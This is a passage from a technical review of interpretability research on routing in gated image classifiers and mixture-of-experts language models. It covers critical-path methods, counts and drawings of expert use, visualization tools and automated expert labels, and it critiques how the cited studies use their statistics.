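Both paths always run and the gates only set the mixture, so routing is a matter of degree, as in capsule networks. In the drawings, thicker and darker blue lines show stronger gates, and red boxes show how active each path is.

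Tissera and colleagues drew the routes of photographs of a hummingbird against green grass, a hummingbird against blue sky, and an electric ray in blue water. At an early crossing, one pair of gates had similar values for the two blue pictures and different values for the bird on green. At a late crossing, another pair had similar values for the two birds and different values for the ray. The drawings suggest that early gates respond to simple properties such as colour, and late gates to body shape or kind of animal.

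Three images can't establish this. In any set of three, two will have the closest gate values. The network has about a dozen pairs of gates, so if all of them responded at random, about four would put the two blue pictures closest together and about four would put the two birds closest. An observer could then pick one pair of each sort and give a plausible explanation for both. The sky and water are also smooth as well as blue, and the two birds share a perch and a posture as well as a species, so the gates could be responding to any of these features.

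To supplement the three pictures, Tissera and colleagues found the ten validation images with the highest values and the ten with the lowest for each of four gates. They also adjusted an artificial image step by step to raise each gate's value as far as possible. With both methods, the early gate responded most strongly to blue, and the late one to the poses and patterns of birds. Across all the validation images of four classes, white sharks, usually photographed in blue water, had high values at the early gate, while the values for hummingbirds, scorpions and sea snakes were spread evenly. Hummingbirds had high values at the late gate.

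This is much better evidence about what the gates respond to, especially the artificial images, because the researchers changed the input and observed the gate. A direct test would be to change only the colour of the background behind one hummingbird. But none of this evidence shows what effect the gates have, because Tissera and colleagues never set a gate by hand to see whether the classifier would then mistake the bird for something else.

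Their accuracy figures do measure how much image-dependent gates help overall. In smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the error rate was 9.26% with a single path, 7.89% with two paths and learned but fixed mixing, and 7.03% with two paths and gates. More than half of the improvement came without routing that varied between images, which fits the result from the resolution grid.

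### Fitting gates to an ordinary network

Most image classifiers have no gates to map. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls a method passive if it explains a network that has already been trained, and active if it changes the network's design or training to make it easier to interpret. The best-known passive method for finding routes comes from *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018).

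Their main example is VGG-16, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each of its convolutional layers applies many small filters to the image, and the output of one filter is a channel. For a given image, Wang, Su and colleagues multiply every channel by an artificial gate $\lambda$ that is zero or positive. They then look for gate values that keep the prediction while shrinking as many gates as possible:

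$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ -\sum_c p_c \log q_c + \gamma \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

The original network gives category $c$ the probability $p_c$ and the gated network gives it $q_c$. The first term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree, and the second adds a penalty for every open gate. All gates start at 1. The search adjusts them in 30 small steps on the same image, without changing the network's parameters, and keeps the best gate values that leave the top category unchanged. The channels whose gates remain open form the critical path. Because the target is the network's own prediction, the method works equally well on images the network misclassifies.

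On average, 13.5% of the channels in VGG-16 were enough to preserve the top category. Simpler methods that discarded the channels with the smallest weights or outputs had to keep about 89%. In supplementary results, the figure was 22% for AlexNet, an older classifier, and 12% for ResNet-50, a deeper one.

Wang, Su and colleagues also tested the paths by ablation. Zeroing the top 1% of critical channels, which make up 0.13% of all channels, cut VGG-16's accuracy by about 34%, and zeroing the whole path reduced it to nearly zero. The selected channels clearly matter, but showing how much more they matter than other active channels would require zeroing an equal number of those for comparison.

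The gate values also carried information about the image. Images of the same category had increasingly similar gates in deeper layers. Within a category, clustering photographs by their paths grouped them by layout. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one cluster showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it. When crowd workers compared these groups with ones based on the outputs of a late layer, 52% found the path-based groups more consistent, 22% preferred the others and 26% saw no difference.

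Wang, Su and colleagues then applied the method to adversarial images, which contain small, deliberate changes that are barely noticeable to a person but fool the network. The path of such an image resembled that of the original photograph in early layers, but came to resemble the paths of the attacker's target category in later ones. Classifiers trained on the gate values could tell altered images from real ones fairly well, so the paths are useful for detection whether or not they explain the predictions.

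### The objection from dead neurons

VGG-16 runs all of its channels for every image, so it never used these paths. The search finds a smaller network that gives the same answer but may reach it in a different way. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can happen.

In networks like VGG-16, a neuron outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. Khakzar and colleagues call such a neuron dead for that image. Suppose neuron R receives +2 from neuron P and −3 from neuron Q. The sum is −1, so R is dead. If a search for the "critical path" removes Q, R receives +2 and becomes active. R may then help to produce the right category and end up on the path, though it contributed nothing to the original prediction.

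Khakzar and colleagues designed a search that deliberately removes live neurons and spares dead ones while still preserving the network's response. When they ran it on VGG-16 for 1,000 photographs and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of those kept had originally been dead. A path can therefore preserve the network's response even when most of its neurons contributed nothing to that response originally.

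The paths found by Wang, Su and colleagues are much less affected by this problem, since only about 8% of their selected neurons had been dead. This seems to be because all the gates start at 1, so the search begins from the original network and stays close to it. When Khakzar and colleagues started the gates at random values, the paths moved away from the originally active neurons, and images generated to excite those paths looked like noise. The objection is therefore serious for the selection rule but only mild for the published paths, whose quality depended on a starting value that the 2018 paper doesn't discuss.

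Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by how much they affect the output. (They call this a neuron's contribution, but it is an estimated effect, unlike the contribution of an expert, which measures only size.) If a neuron's output is $a$ and the network's response is $\Phi$, the simplest estimate of the effect of removing the neuron is

$$c = \left|\,a\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a}\right|.$$

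If a neuron's output is 2 and raising it by one unit would raise the response by 0.5, the neuron's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A more careful version averages the derivative as the neuron's output rises from zero to its actual value. The path consists of the neurons with the highest scores in the whole network. A dead neuron can't enter the path because its output is $a = 0$, so its score is always 0.

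To trace one of these paths back to the image, Khakzar and colleagues freeze every neuron outside the path at its actual output and compute how the response changes with each pixel. They prove that the simplified network is linear for small changes to the image, which makes the resulting pixel map stable.

The pixel maps passed several tests. They changed when the researchers replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, as an explanation of that network should. In a harder test, the researchers deleted the pixels marked as important and retrained the network on the altered images. On photographs of birds, accuracy fell much further than with a similar method applied directly to pixels, and about as far as with Grad-CAM, an established method that uses no paths. These results support the pixel maps more directly than the paths behind them. The simple score also considers one neuron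 at a time, so if either of two neurons could do the same job, both may look unimportant.

Later methods draw routes without fitting any gates. *PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) groups the hidden states at each layer into clusters and draws how images pass from cluster to cluster, with wide bands for common sequences. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, four sequences covered 97% of the zeros, one for each of four writing styles. The network has no branches, so the bands show which images it represents similarly, given the number of clusters the researchers chose (30 in one layer and 15 in the next).

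In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) follow each pixel forward through the filters of a trained VGG-16. They find that images of the same category have more consistent main pathways than images of different categories. But their calculation adds 1 to every filter weight, so weights of −0.02 and +0.02 count as 0.98 and 1.02. A pathway's strength can therefore be quite different from the pixel's effect in the real network.

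### What a map leaves open

For a network with built-in gates, a map shows exactly which paths were open and how much weight each had. Maps of many images also show how much the routes vary. This is how Botos and colleagues noticed that a network designed to adapt to each image was barely doing so. Paths fitted to a network without gates are less certain, because the original network ran all of its paths.

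A route map does not show why a gate opened or what another route would have produced, and neither does a log of experts or a drawing of token routes in a language model. To test why a gate opened, researchers would need pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the same horse pasted into the same field at two sizes. They would also have to close a path and check whether the network labels the pixels differently to learn what effect the path has.

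## Counts and drawings of expert use in language models

An image network like that of Li and colleagues gives each street scene one route, so the routes for several scenes can be drawn together. A language model gives every token its own route, which means several hundred routes for a page of text. Researchers have therefore mostly begun by counting how often a model's routers select each expert on different kinds of text. Drawings came later, and many of them show these counts.

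### Topics and indentation

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the report on an early open model with 8 experts per layer, examined whether experts specialise in subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. It compared expert use on several parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from varied sources. At every layer, the experts were used in very similar proportions for scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The only exception was a set of mathematics exercises, for which the proportions differed slightly.

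The form of the text had a clearer effect. In computer code, indentation tokens always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Consecutive tokens also often shared experts, but some sharing would happen by chance, because two tokens that each pick two of eight experts at random will have at least one in common 46% of the time.

A router can produce a topic pattern in the counts without having learned to recognise topics. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compared trained routers with routers frozen at their random starting values. When the router chose experts for a whole passage at once, both kinds gave similar counts, with weak differences between topics. A frozen router can produce these differences because any linear map gives similar scores to similar hidden states. When the router chose experts token by token, as current language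 models do, even the trained router showed no specialisation by topic.

Reports on later models usually find differences between domains. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral is an exception because its experts began as copies of a single trained network. But *RouterInterp* repeated the Pile count on a newer model and found that each subset's share of an expert's tokens was close to its share of the corpus. The disagreement is partly about what to divide the counts by.

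### A "Spanish expert" that mostly processes other languages

Suppose an expert receives 12.5% of all tokens and 25% of Spanish ones, and that Spanish makes up 2% of the corpus. A million tokens would then divide as follows:

| | Spanish | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the expert | 5,000 | 120,000 | 125,000 |
| Not sent to it | 15,000 | 860,000 | 875,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

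A chart of expert use on Spanish text would show this expert at twice its usual rate, and the chart would be right. But Spanish is only 4% of what the expert processes:

$$P(\text{Spanish} \mid \text{expert}) = \frac{P(\text{expert} \mid \text{Spanish})\,P(\text{Spanish})}{P(\text{expert})} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.02}{0.125} = 0.04.$$

Anyone who called it the Spanish expert would be wrong about 96% of its work.

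The 4% depends on the corpus as well as the router. If half the test corpus were Spanish and the router behaved as before, Spanish would make up 67% of the expert's load. Researchers often test models on equal amounts of text from each domain, which can make an expert look far more specialised than it would on ordinary text.

### Word meaning and language

Comparing texts on different topics is an imprecise test of routing, because the texts differ in many ways. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, made narrower comparisons using about a thousand pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and in one about sound carrying over water. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. The researchers asked each model to define the word in context and counted how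 many experts the model used for both sentences.

Raw overlap isn't comparable between models, because two tokens share more experts by chance when there are fewer to choose from. With $N$ experts, $k$ of which run, two random selections share $k^2/N$ on average. If the actual number shared is $o$, the corrected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

The chance-corrected overlap score is 0 when two sets of experts overlap as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random sets share 0.25 experts on average, and two sets that share five experts score 0.61. Mixtral runs 2 of 8, and two sets that share one expert score 0.33.

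In all six models tested, overlap was higher when the word kept its sense. Olson and colleagues also kept the sentence fixed and changed the word. If meaning affects routing, replacing "glorious" with "splendid" in a remark about a show should change the route less than replacing it with "notable". The word closer in meaning again gave higher overlap in every model. The differences were statistically clear and tended to be largest in the middle layers, but they were only a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means identical sets, so two senses of a word still share nearly as many experts as two uses of the same sense.

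Olson and colleagues also report that the effect grows with model size, except in Llama-4-Scout. Six models from three families are weak evidence for a trend. The largest, DeepSeek-R1, also has the most experts, and because it is a reasoning model, it was prompted differently from the older models.

Translations allow another comparison because they keep the content fixed while changing nearly every token. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran four models on the same passages in English and in other languages. They averaged the router's probabilities over all the tokens of each passage, because the words of a translation don't line up one for one, and measured how far each average was from the English one. The distance was large in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. This U shape was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B.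 OLMoE, which was trained on English, showed it clearly only for languages it could partly handle, such as French and Chinese.

Medical and mathematical texts showed the reverse pattern, though more weakly, with routing that differed most from that of general text in the middle layers. Someone studying whether experts specialise by language or by subject could therefore reach opposite conclusions from different layers of the same model.

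In those middle layers, the models answered reading questions better in languages whose routing was more like that of English. The correlation between a language's routing distance from English and accuracy ran from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and from −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. Similar routing might help the model understand a language, or more training text in that language might produce both the similar routing and the better answers. Counts can't separate these explanations.

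Bandarkar and colleagues also found that tokens within a non-English language shared experts more than English tokens did, especially in the last layers. They attribute this to load balancing on mostly English data. Because English makes up most of the load, the training penalty forces its tokens to spread over all the experts. If a language makes up only 1% of the data, all its tokens can go to a few experts with little effect on the balance. A count concentrated on a few experts may therefore reflect how rare a kind of text was in training more than how distinctively the model processes it.

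### Experts that are busy everywhere

Several studies find that a few experts process a large share of tokens whatever the subject. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) counted expert use in DeepSeekMoE, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts for each token. They called an expert specialised in a domain if it processed significantly more than 9.4% (6/64) of that domain's tokens, the share it would get if all experts were used equally. Few experts met this threshold, and a very small number accounted for over half of the routing decisions.

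By that definition, an expert that received 30% of the tokens in each of English, French and mathematics would be specialised in all three. Finding specialists requires comparing an expert's rate in one domain with its rate in the others.

Chaudhari and colleagues also argue that using only the top-weighted expert gives nearly the same result as using all six. The hidden state after adding only that expert's output has a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 with the state after adding all six outputs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. But both states include the same incoming hidden state, which can make them similar whatever the experts output. If the incoming state has length 3, and the two additions have length 1 and are at right angles to it and to each other, the results still have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Better evidence is that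 running the model with one expert per layer raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 5%.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a "standing committee", a small group of experts in a layer that the router favours across most domains. They grouped the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, into nine domains and recorded the router's weights at the last token of each question. An expert was a candidate for a layer's committee if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains. Of these candidates, they kept those with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation in rank. In the layers they present as examples, the committee had two to five experts and took up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

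For the committee with the largest share, the paper gives a ratio of 35.8, which compares committee members with the other experts in the layer. The paper describes it as a comparison with a uniform baseline, but the four members' share was about 11 times what it would be if all experts were used equally.

Even that overstates their dominance, because only six experts run in this model. If the same six ran for every question with equal weights, any four would take 66.7%. The last column of the table gives this equal-weight share for each committee.

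| Model and layer | Experts run per token | Committee size | Committee's share of weight | Share if the same experts always ran with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 3 | 6 | 4 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 11 | 6 | 3 | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19 | 6 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| OLMoE, 2 | 8 | 3 | 43.9% | 37.5% |
| OLMoE, 8 | 8 | 2 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE, 16 | 8 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
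| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 | 8 | 4 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 33 | 8 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 46 | 8 | 3 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

Most of each committee's share follows from its size. The main finding is that nearly the same experts run in every domain. On average, the top-$k$ sets of two domains shared 87% of their combined members.

Chernov (2025), in *Evaluating Expert Contributions in a MoE LLM for Quiz-Based Tasks*, counted which experts OLMoE used when it was about to answer MMLU questions. Across 14,042 questions, only 10 to 29 of the 64 experts in each layer ever ran at that point, and seven experts in the first layer ran for over 95% of the questions. This repetition is not very surprising, since the last token of a multiple-choice question tends to be the same whether the subject is law or chemistry. Chernov concludes that the idle experts could be removed for such quizzes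 without loss. But the count covers only the token position where the model answers, and the model may need those experts to read the question.

A well-balanced model can still have a committee of experts at one position, because load balancing evens out expert use over the whole training text. The ends of quiz questions are a tiny part of that text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the committee handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, while other experts supply specialised knowledge. Their chart marks a pairing of token and expert if the token repeatedly activates the expert in at least three domains. Words like "the" and "which" can easily meet this criterion because they occur in every domain. A chemical symbol rarely occurs outside chemistry, so it could seldom meet the criterion even if it always went to the same expert.

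They also tested the committee by suppressing it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3% in the three layers reported, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. These experts clearly matter, but the paper acknowledges that it has no systematic comparison with suppressing random experts or experts used equally often. In the worst case, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were right, while guessing among four options would give 25%. The model seems more likely to have lost the ability to answer in the expected way than a particular kind of reasoning.

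### One problem, sixty solvers

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that the committees reflect information that the hidden states share, perhaps because the test texts share a format. They also worked with much longer texts, and in three case studies a text's subject poorly predicted which experts processed it.

In one experiment, 60 models each solved 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and three mixture-of-experts models then read all the solutions. For each solution, the researchers found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing selections. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. The sets overlapped by about 60% for solutions to the same problem by different models, and by about the same amount for solutions to different problems by the same model. The overlap was considerably higher for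 repeated solutions to one problem by one model.

So changing the author altered expert use about as much as changing the problem did. Since the same three models processed every text, the difference must come from the texts, for instance from their wording, layout or method of solution.

The 60% overlap means little by itself, because large sets overlap by chance. Two random sets of 40 experts out of 64 would share 25 on average, which is 45% of the 55 experts that appear in at least one set. The comparison between the conditions is more informative, and it is evidence against the idea that each kind of mathematics has its own experts.

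The second case study followed expert use from the prompt into the answer. The model Ling-mini was given pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept to explain, the use of plain or mathematical language, or the language in which to solve a problem. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. While it generated the answers, expert use stayed similar in some pairs and diverged sharply in others, and the prompt-stage counts did not indicate which pairs would diverge. An audit that recorded routing only during prompt processing could therefore miss most of the variation.

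In the third, gpt-oss-20b processed a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, and in the deeper layers it used almost exactly the same experts for both. The researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the ones the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts from four unrelated topics, but it rose substantially on text that included the model's answers.

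Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that this collapse occurs because gpt-oss begins its answers with much the same few tokens for any prompt, and the last layers may already be preparing them. Removing the chat formatting from the input reduced the collapse in gpt-oss, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT, a model without a reasoning format, showed no comparable collapse. The effect may be limited to one family of models, but it is a good reason for caution about deep layers, where the routes may have more to do with the text the model is about to write than with the text it is reading.

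### Tools that display averages

Tools for inspecting routes have to compress them to fit on a screen, usually by averaging. Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang (2025), in *MixtureKit*, offer software that builds a mixture of experts out of several existing models and displays its routing. In their example, one expert comes from a model trained on Egyptian Arabic in Arabic script, one from a model trained on Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, and one from the general model that both started from. The display colours each word of a prompt by its main expert and gives a percentage for every expert. If a token passes $R$ routers on its way through the model, and router $r$ gives expert $e$ the gate weight $g_e(r)$, the percentage is the plain average

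$$\bar{g}_e = \frac{g_e(1) + g_e(2) + \dots + g_e(R)}{R}.$$

The average makes sense here because "the Arabic-script expert" comes from the same source model in every layer. In an ordinary mixture of experts, an expert's number means nothing outside its own layer, so averaging weights by number across layers would combine the weights of unrelated experts.

Even where averaging across layers is legitimate, it can hide a change in routing. Suppose the Arabic-script expert has a weight of 0.9 for a word in the first half of the layers and 0.1 in the second half. The average is 0.5, the same as for a word split evenly between two experts in every layer. Chamma and colleagues let users restrict the average to chosen layers, so a user who compared the two halves would see the difference.

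The paper first describes a word's colour as that of the expert with the most votes across layers, and later as that of the expert with the highest average weight. These can be different experts. With two experts and ten layers, an expert with a weight of 0.55 in six layers and 0.1 in the other four gets the most votes but has an average weight of only 0.37. The paper also calls the average weight a "contribution", although it doesn't include the size of each expert's output.

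*Self-MoE* (2024) describes a model with experts for domains such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, and charts each expert's weight on each benchmark, averaged over tokens and layers. Coding tasks mostly went to the coding expert and knowledge tasks to the knowledge expert. According to the paper, this makes the system's decisions "interpretable and trustworthy". The chart supports the claim that the router tends to match tasks to experts, but it doesn't show individual decisions, and it can't show whether a different expert would have given a worse answer.

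Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh (2026) built a more detailed tool, *MoEXViz*, for three open models. It plays back recorded runs in a web browser, so it needs no specialised hardware. One part animates how a prompt moves through the layers and displays the arithmetic behind each routing decision. Another compares expert use on code, mathematics, biomedical text, legal text, creative writing and conversation, with grids of activation rates, rankings of the busiest experts, and a map that places experts with similar usage close together. Clicking on a bar shows a sample of the tokens behind it, so a user can check whether a "legal" expert is processing legal terms or just commas.

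MoEXViz also has a score that corrects for experts that are busy everywhere. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{expert's activation rate in the domain}}{\text{its average rate over the six domains}}.$$

An expert that processes 20% of legal tokens and averages 5% over the six domains scores 2 for law. Since the average includes the domain being scored, the highest possible score is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, which an expert reaches when it runs only in that domain.

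Other views lack this correction. The ranking of top experts uses raw rates, so an expert that has a high rate in every domain can top every list. The map colours each expert by the domain with its highest rate, so an expert with a rate of 10.1% on legal text and 10.0% on everything else gets the legal colour.

Raman and colleagues compare the busiest experts for biomedical and legal text in the final layer. Six of the top eight differ in OLMoE, one of the top two in JetMoE and two of the top six in DeepSeek-MoE. Random selections would differ by 7, 1.5 and 5.4 on average. Correcting for chance as Olson and colleagues do gives overlap scores of 0.14, 0.33 and 0.63. The two domains therefore share far more experts than expected by chance in DeepSeek-MoE, but only slightly more in OLMoE. Each domain has only five prompts, which Raman and colleagues say is too few to establish a pattern. Comparing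 two sets of legal prompts would show how much the busiest experts vary within a domain.

### Drawing the paths of a colon

Ye and colleagues draw whole routes instead of averages. Their main figure shows the routes of 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with one panel for each of three uses: before a type in code, before a list or explanation, and between the hours and minutes of a time. Layers run from left to right, each expert is a point in its layer's column, and lines join the highest-ranked expert in each layer to the highest-ranked expert in the next. The model uses eight experts per layer for each token, so the drawing leaves out seven of every eight selections.

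Expert numbers are arbitrary, and with the experts in numerical order even very regular routes would look like a tangle. Ye and colleagues therefore use a standard method for drawing layered networks with few crossing lines. It first orders the experts in each column by how often the model uses them. It then sweeps forwards and backwards through the columns and moves each expert to the average height of its neighbours, weighted by the number of tokens that pass between them:

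$$y_e = \frac{\sum_{e'} n_{e'e}\, y_{e'}}{\sum_{e'} n_{e'e}},$$

where $n_{e'e}$ is the number of tokens that pass between experts $e'$ and $e$, and $y_{e'}$ is the height of $e'$. An expert that receives 30 tokens from an expert at height 1 and 10 from an expert at height 5 moves to height 2. Experts that often follow one another end up at similar heights, and common routes become smooth bands.

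The experts have to be in the same order in every panel. If each panel had its own order, two uses of the colon that used the same experts could appear as different bands, one along the top and the other along the bottom, and different routes could look alike because different experts were drawn at the same height. Ye and colleagues compute a single order from all 500 colons together and use it in every panel, so a point at a given place always stands for the same expert.

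With the order fixed, the three uses still form visibly different bands. The token is identical in all three, so the difference must come from the context. This is more convincing than Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's "apple" example because it rests on hundreds of instances.

It is less clear which feature of the context matters. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the colon's function, but the uses also come from different kinds of text. A type annotation appears in code, and a time has digits on both sides. Routers that responded only to "this is code" or "the last token was a number" could produce much the same picture. Colons that introduce a list inside a code comment would help separate these explanations, since they share their function with the colons in one panel and their surroundings with those in another. Some of the tidiness also comes from arranging the experts to suit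 these tokens, so it would be useful to draw a new set of colons in the same layout.

### Are paths monosemantic?

Ye and colleagues conclude from pictures like this one that, in general, single experts are polysemantic while paths are monosemantic. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that had the same top expert in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. The groups cross languages, as expected from the language-neutral middle layers that Bandarkar and colleagues found.

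Ye and colleagues say these examples represent thousands of similar groups, but they don't report how many of the 10 million tokens belong to such groups. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers, so many of the paths that occur may contain only one or two tokens, and a group with a single token is monosemantic by default.

Path groups are also bound to be more uniform than the groups of tokens assigned to single experts, because they are much smaller. Each expert is the top choice for about 300,000 of the 10 million tokens on average, while tokens on the same path must have the same top expert in each of nine layers. Splitting the tokens nine times in succession by almost any sensible property would produce fairly uniform groups. To show that routing has a special effect, one has to compare the paths with groups of similar size formed in other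 ways.

Ye and colleagues compared the part of the hidden state that the router can use with the part it can't use and with the whole hidden state. They sorted each into 32 clusters per layer and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters from layer 8 to layer 16. An automated scorer then judged whether 100 groups of each kind were interpretable.

At least 95% of the groups passed in all three cases, so by this measure the part of the hidden state that drives routing was no easier to interpret than the rest. Its groups did contain more varied tokens. Ten tokens sampled from a group included on average 4.3 different ones for the part that the router can use, 1.1 for the part that it can't, and 1.4 for the whole hidden state. Groups of the last two kinds mostly repeated one word.

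This is good evidence that the information available to the router is more abstract than the word's identity. It doesn't show that paths are more monosemantic than experts, because a group of ten identical words with the same meaning is as monosemantic as possible, and the test didn't score single experts.

Evidence is mixed on whether single experts have one coherent speciality. *RouterInterp* took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted them by subject. In gpt-oss-20b, they fell into about 11 subjects per expert. One coherent speciality would give 1, and random features would give about 17. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that short descriptions of most single experts in three models scored above 0.8 out of 1 in an automated test. How polysemantic an expert appears evidently depends a good deal on how it is described and scored.

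None of the drawings or tools comes with evidence that people understand a model better after using it. Raman and colleagues present MoEXViz as a demonstration and leave user studies to future work. Chamma and colleagues say their display has proved valuable for spotting idle experts and routing collapse, but they report no test with users. Ye and colleagues report none for their layout either. A test could show people the routes of some tokens, ask them to predict the routes of others, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen only a table of counts.

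## Descriptions of experts in words, scored by prediction

Viewers of a routing diagram have to put the pattern into words themselves. Researchers can also have a language model, the explainer, read passages on which an expert was active and describe what the expert does. A second model, the scorer, reads the description along with new passages and predicts in which of them the expert was active. Researchers then score the description by checking these predictions against the routing log.

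The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the passages marked active that really were active, and recall is the share of the active passages that the scorer found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose the expert was active in 10 of 20 passages, and the scorer marks 8 passages as active, 6 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. A scorer that ignored the description and marked all 20 passages as active would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would also be 0.67. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for marking every passage as active.

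### The neurons inside experts

Whether a few words can describe an expert depends partly on its neurons, the intermediate numbers it computes between reading the hidden state and producing its output. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if unrelated concepts share neurons, which is called superposition. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found less superposition in small artificial models when the router ran a smaller fraction of the experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six mixtures of experts with six dense models, in which each layer has a single feed-forward network that runs for every token.

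Herbst and colleagues used 58 concepts, such as verbs, numerators of fractions and comments in code. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They picked the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between the two halves, trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone, and tested it on tokens held back from training. If the classifier does as well with one neuron as with 64, that neuron more or less represents the concept. They repeated this for every layer, and for every expert in mixture-of-experts models, and kept the best result for each concept.

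Expert neurons scored higher than dense ones, especially at $k = 1$. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven billion. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

Keeping the best result favours mixtures of experts in this comparison, because they have more candidates. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from and the dense model has 32 layers, so OLMoE's best result would tend to be higher even if all the neurons were equally clean. The same problem affects the trend with sparsity, since Mixtral has 256 experts in total and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144.

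Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of the test tokens that reach an expert are verbs, always answering "verb" gives an F1 of 0.95. The paper describes balancing the examples before this filter but not after it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that expert neurons in two mixtures of experts looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them, and almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the router's sorting, so the probing results may reflect the routers more than the neurons.

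### Short labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then studied whole experts instead of neurons. They split two million tokens of varied text into 32-token snippets and ran them through OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they ranked the snippets by contribution rather than gate weight and kept the top 40.

The explainer, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, received 20 of these snippets and the three words that the expert's output promoted most at its peaks. The researchers found these words with the logit lens, which multiplies the output by the matrix that the studied model uses at the end to score every word in its vocabulary. The explainer then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. Gemini was also the scorer and, in that role, received 10 more of the expert's top snippets and 10 on which other experts in the layer were active.

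Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9. The labels describe narrow tasks more often than academic subjects. An expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label had a perfect score. Another completes role-playing game jargon, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad domains or particular tokens.

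To find support that didn't depend on labels, they sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The LaTeX expert scored 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000, and late-layer experts in general scored highest with the finest clusters. Part of this rise is arithmetic, since merging clusters can never increase the difference between two distributions. But an expert that promoted a whole subject evenly would score about the same at every level of detail, so the large rise suggests that these experts promote some words within a subject more than others.

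The paper also examines five labels that failed, all because the explainer described too narrow a pattern. One expert predicted verbs after words like "can" and "to". Because the examples included "defeat", "dominate" and "prevail", the explainer labelled it as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming. Using this label, the scorer marked only a tenth of the passages it should have, though all those it marked were correct, giving an F1 of 0.18.

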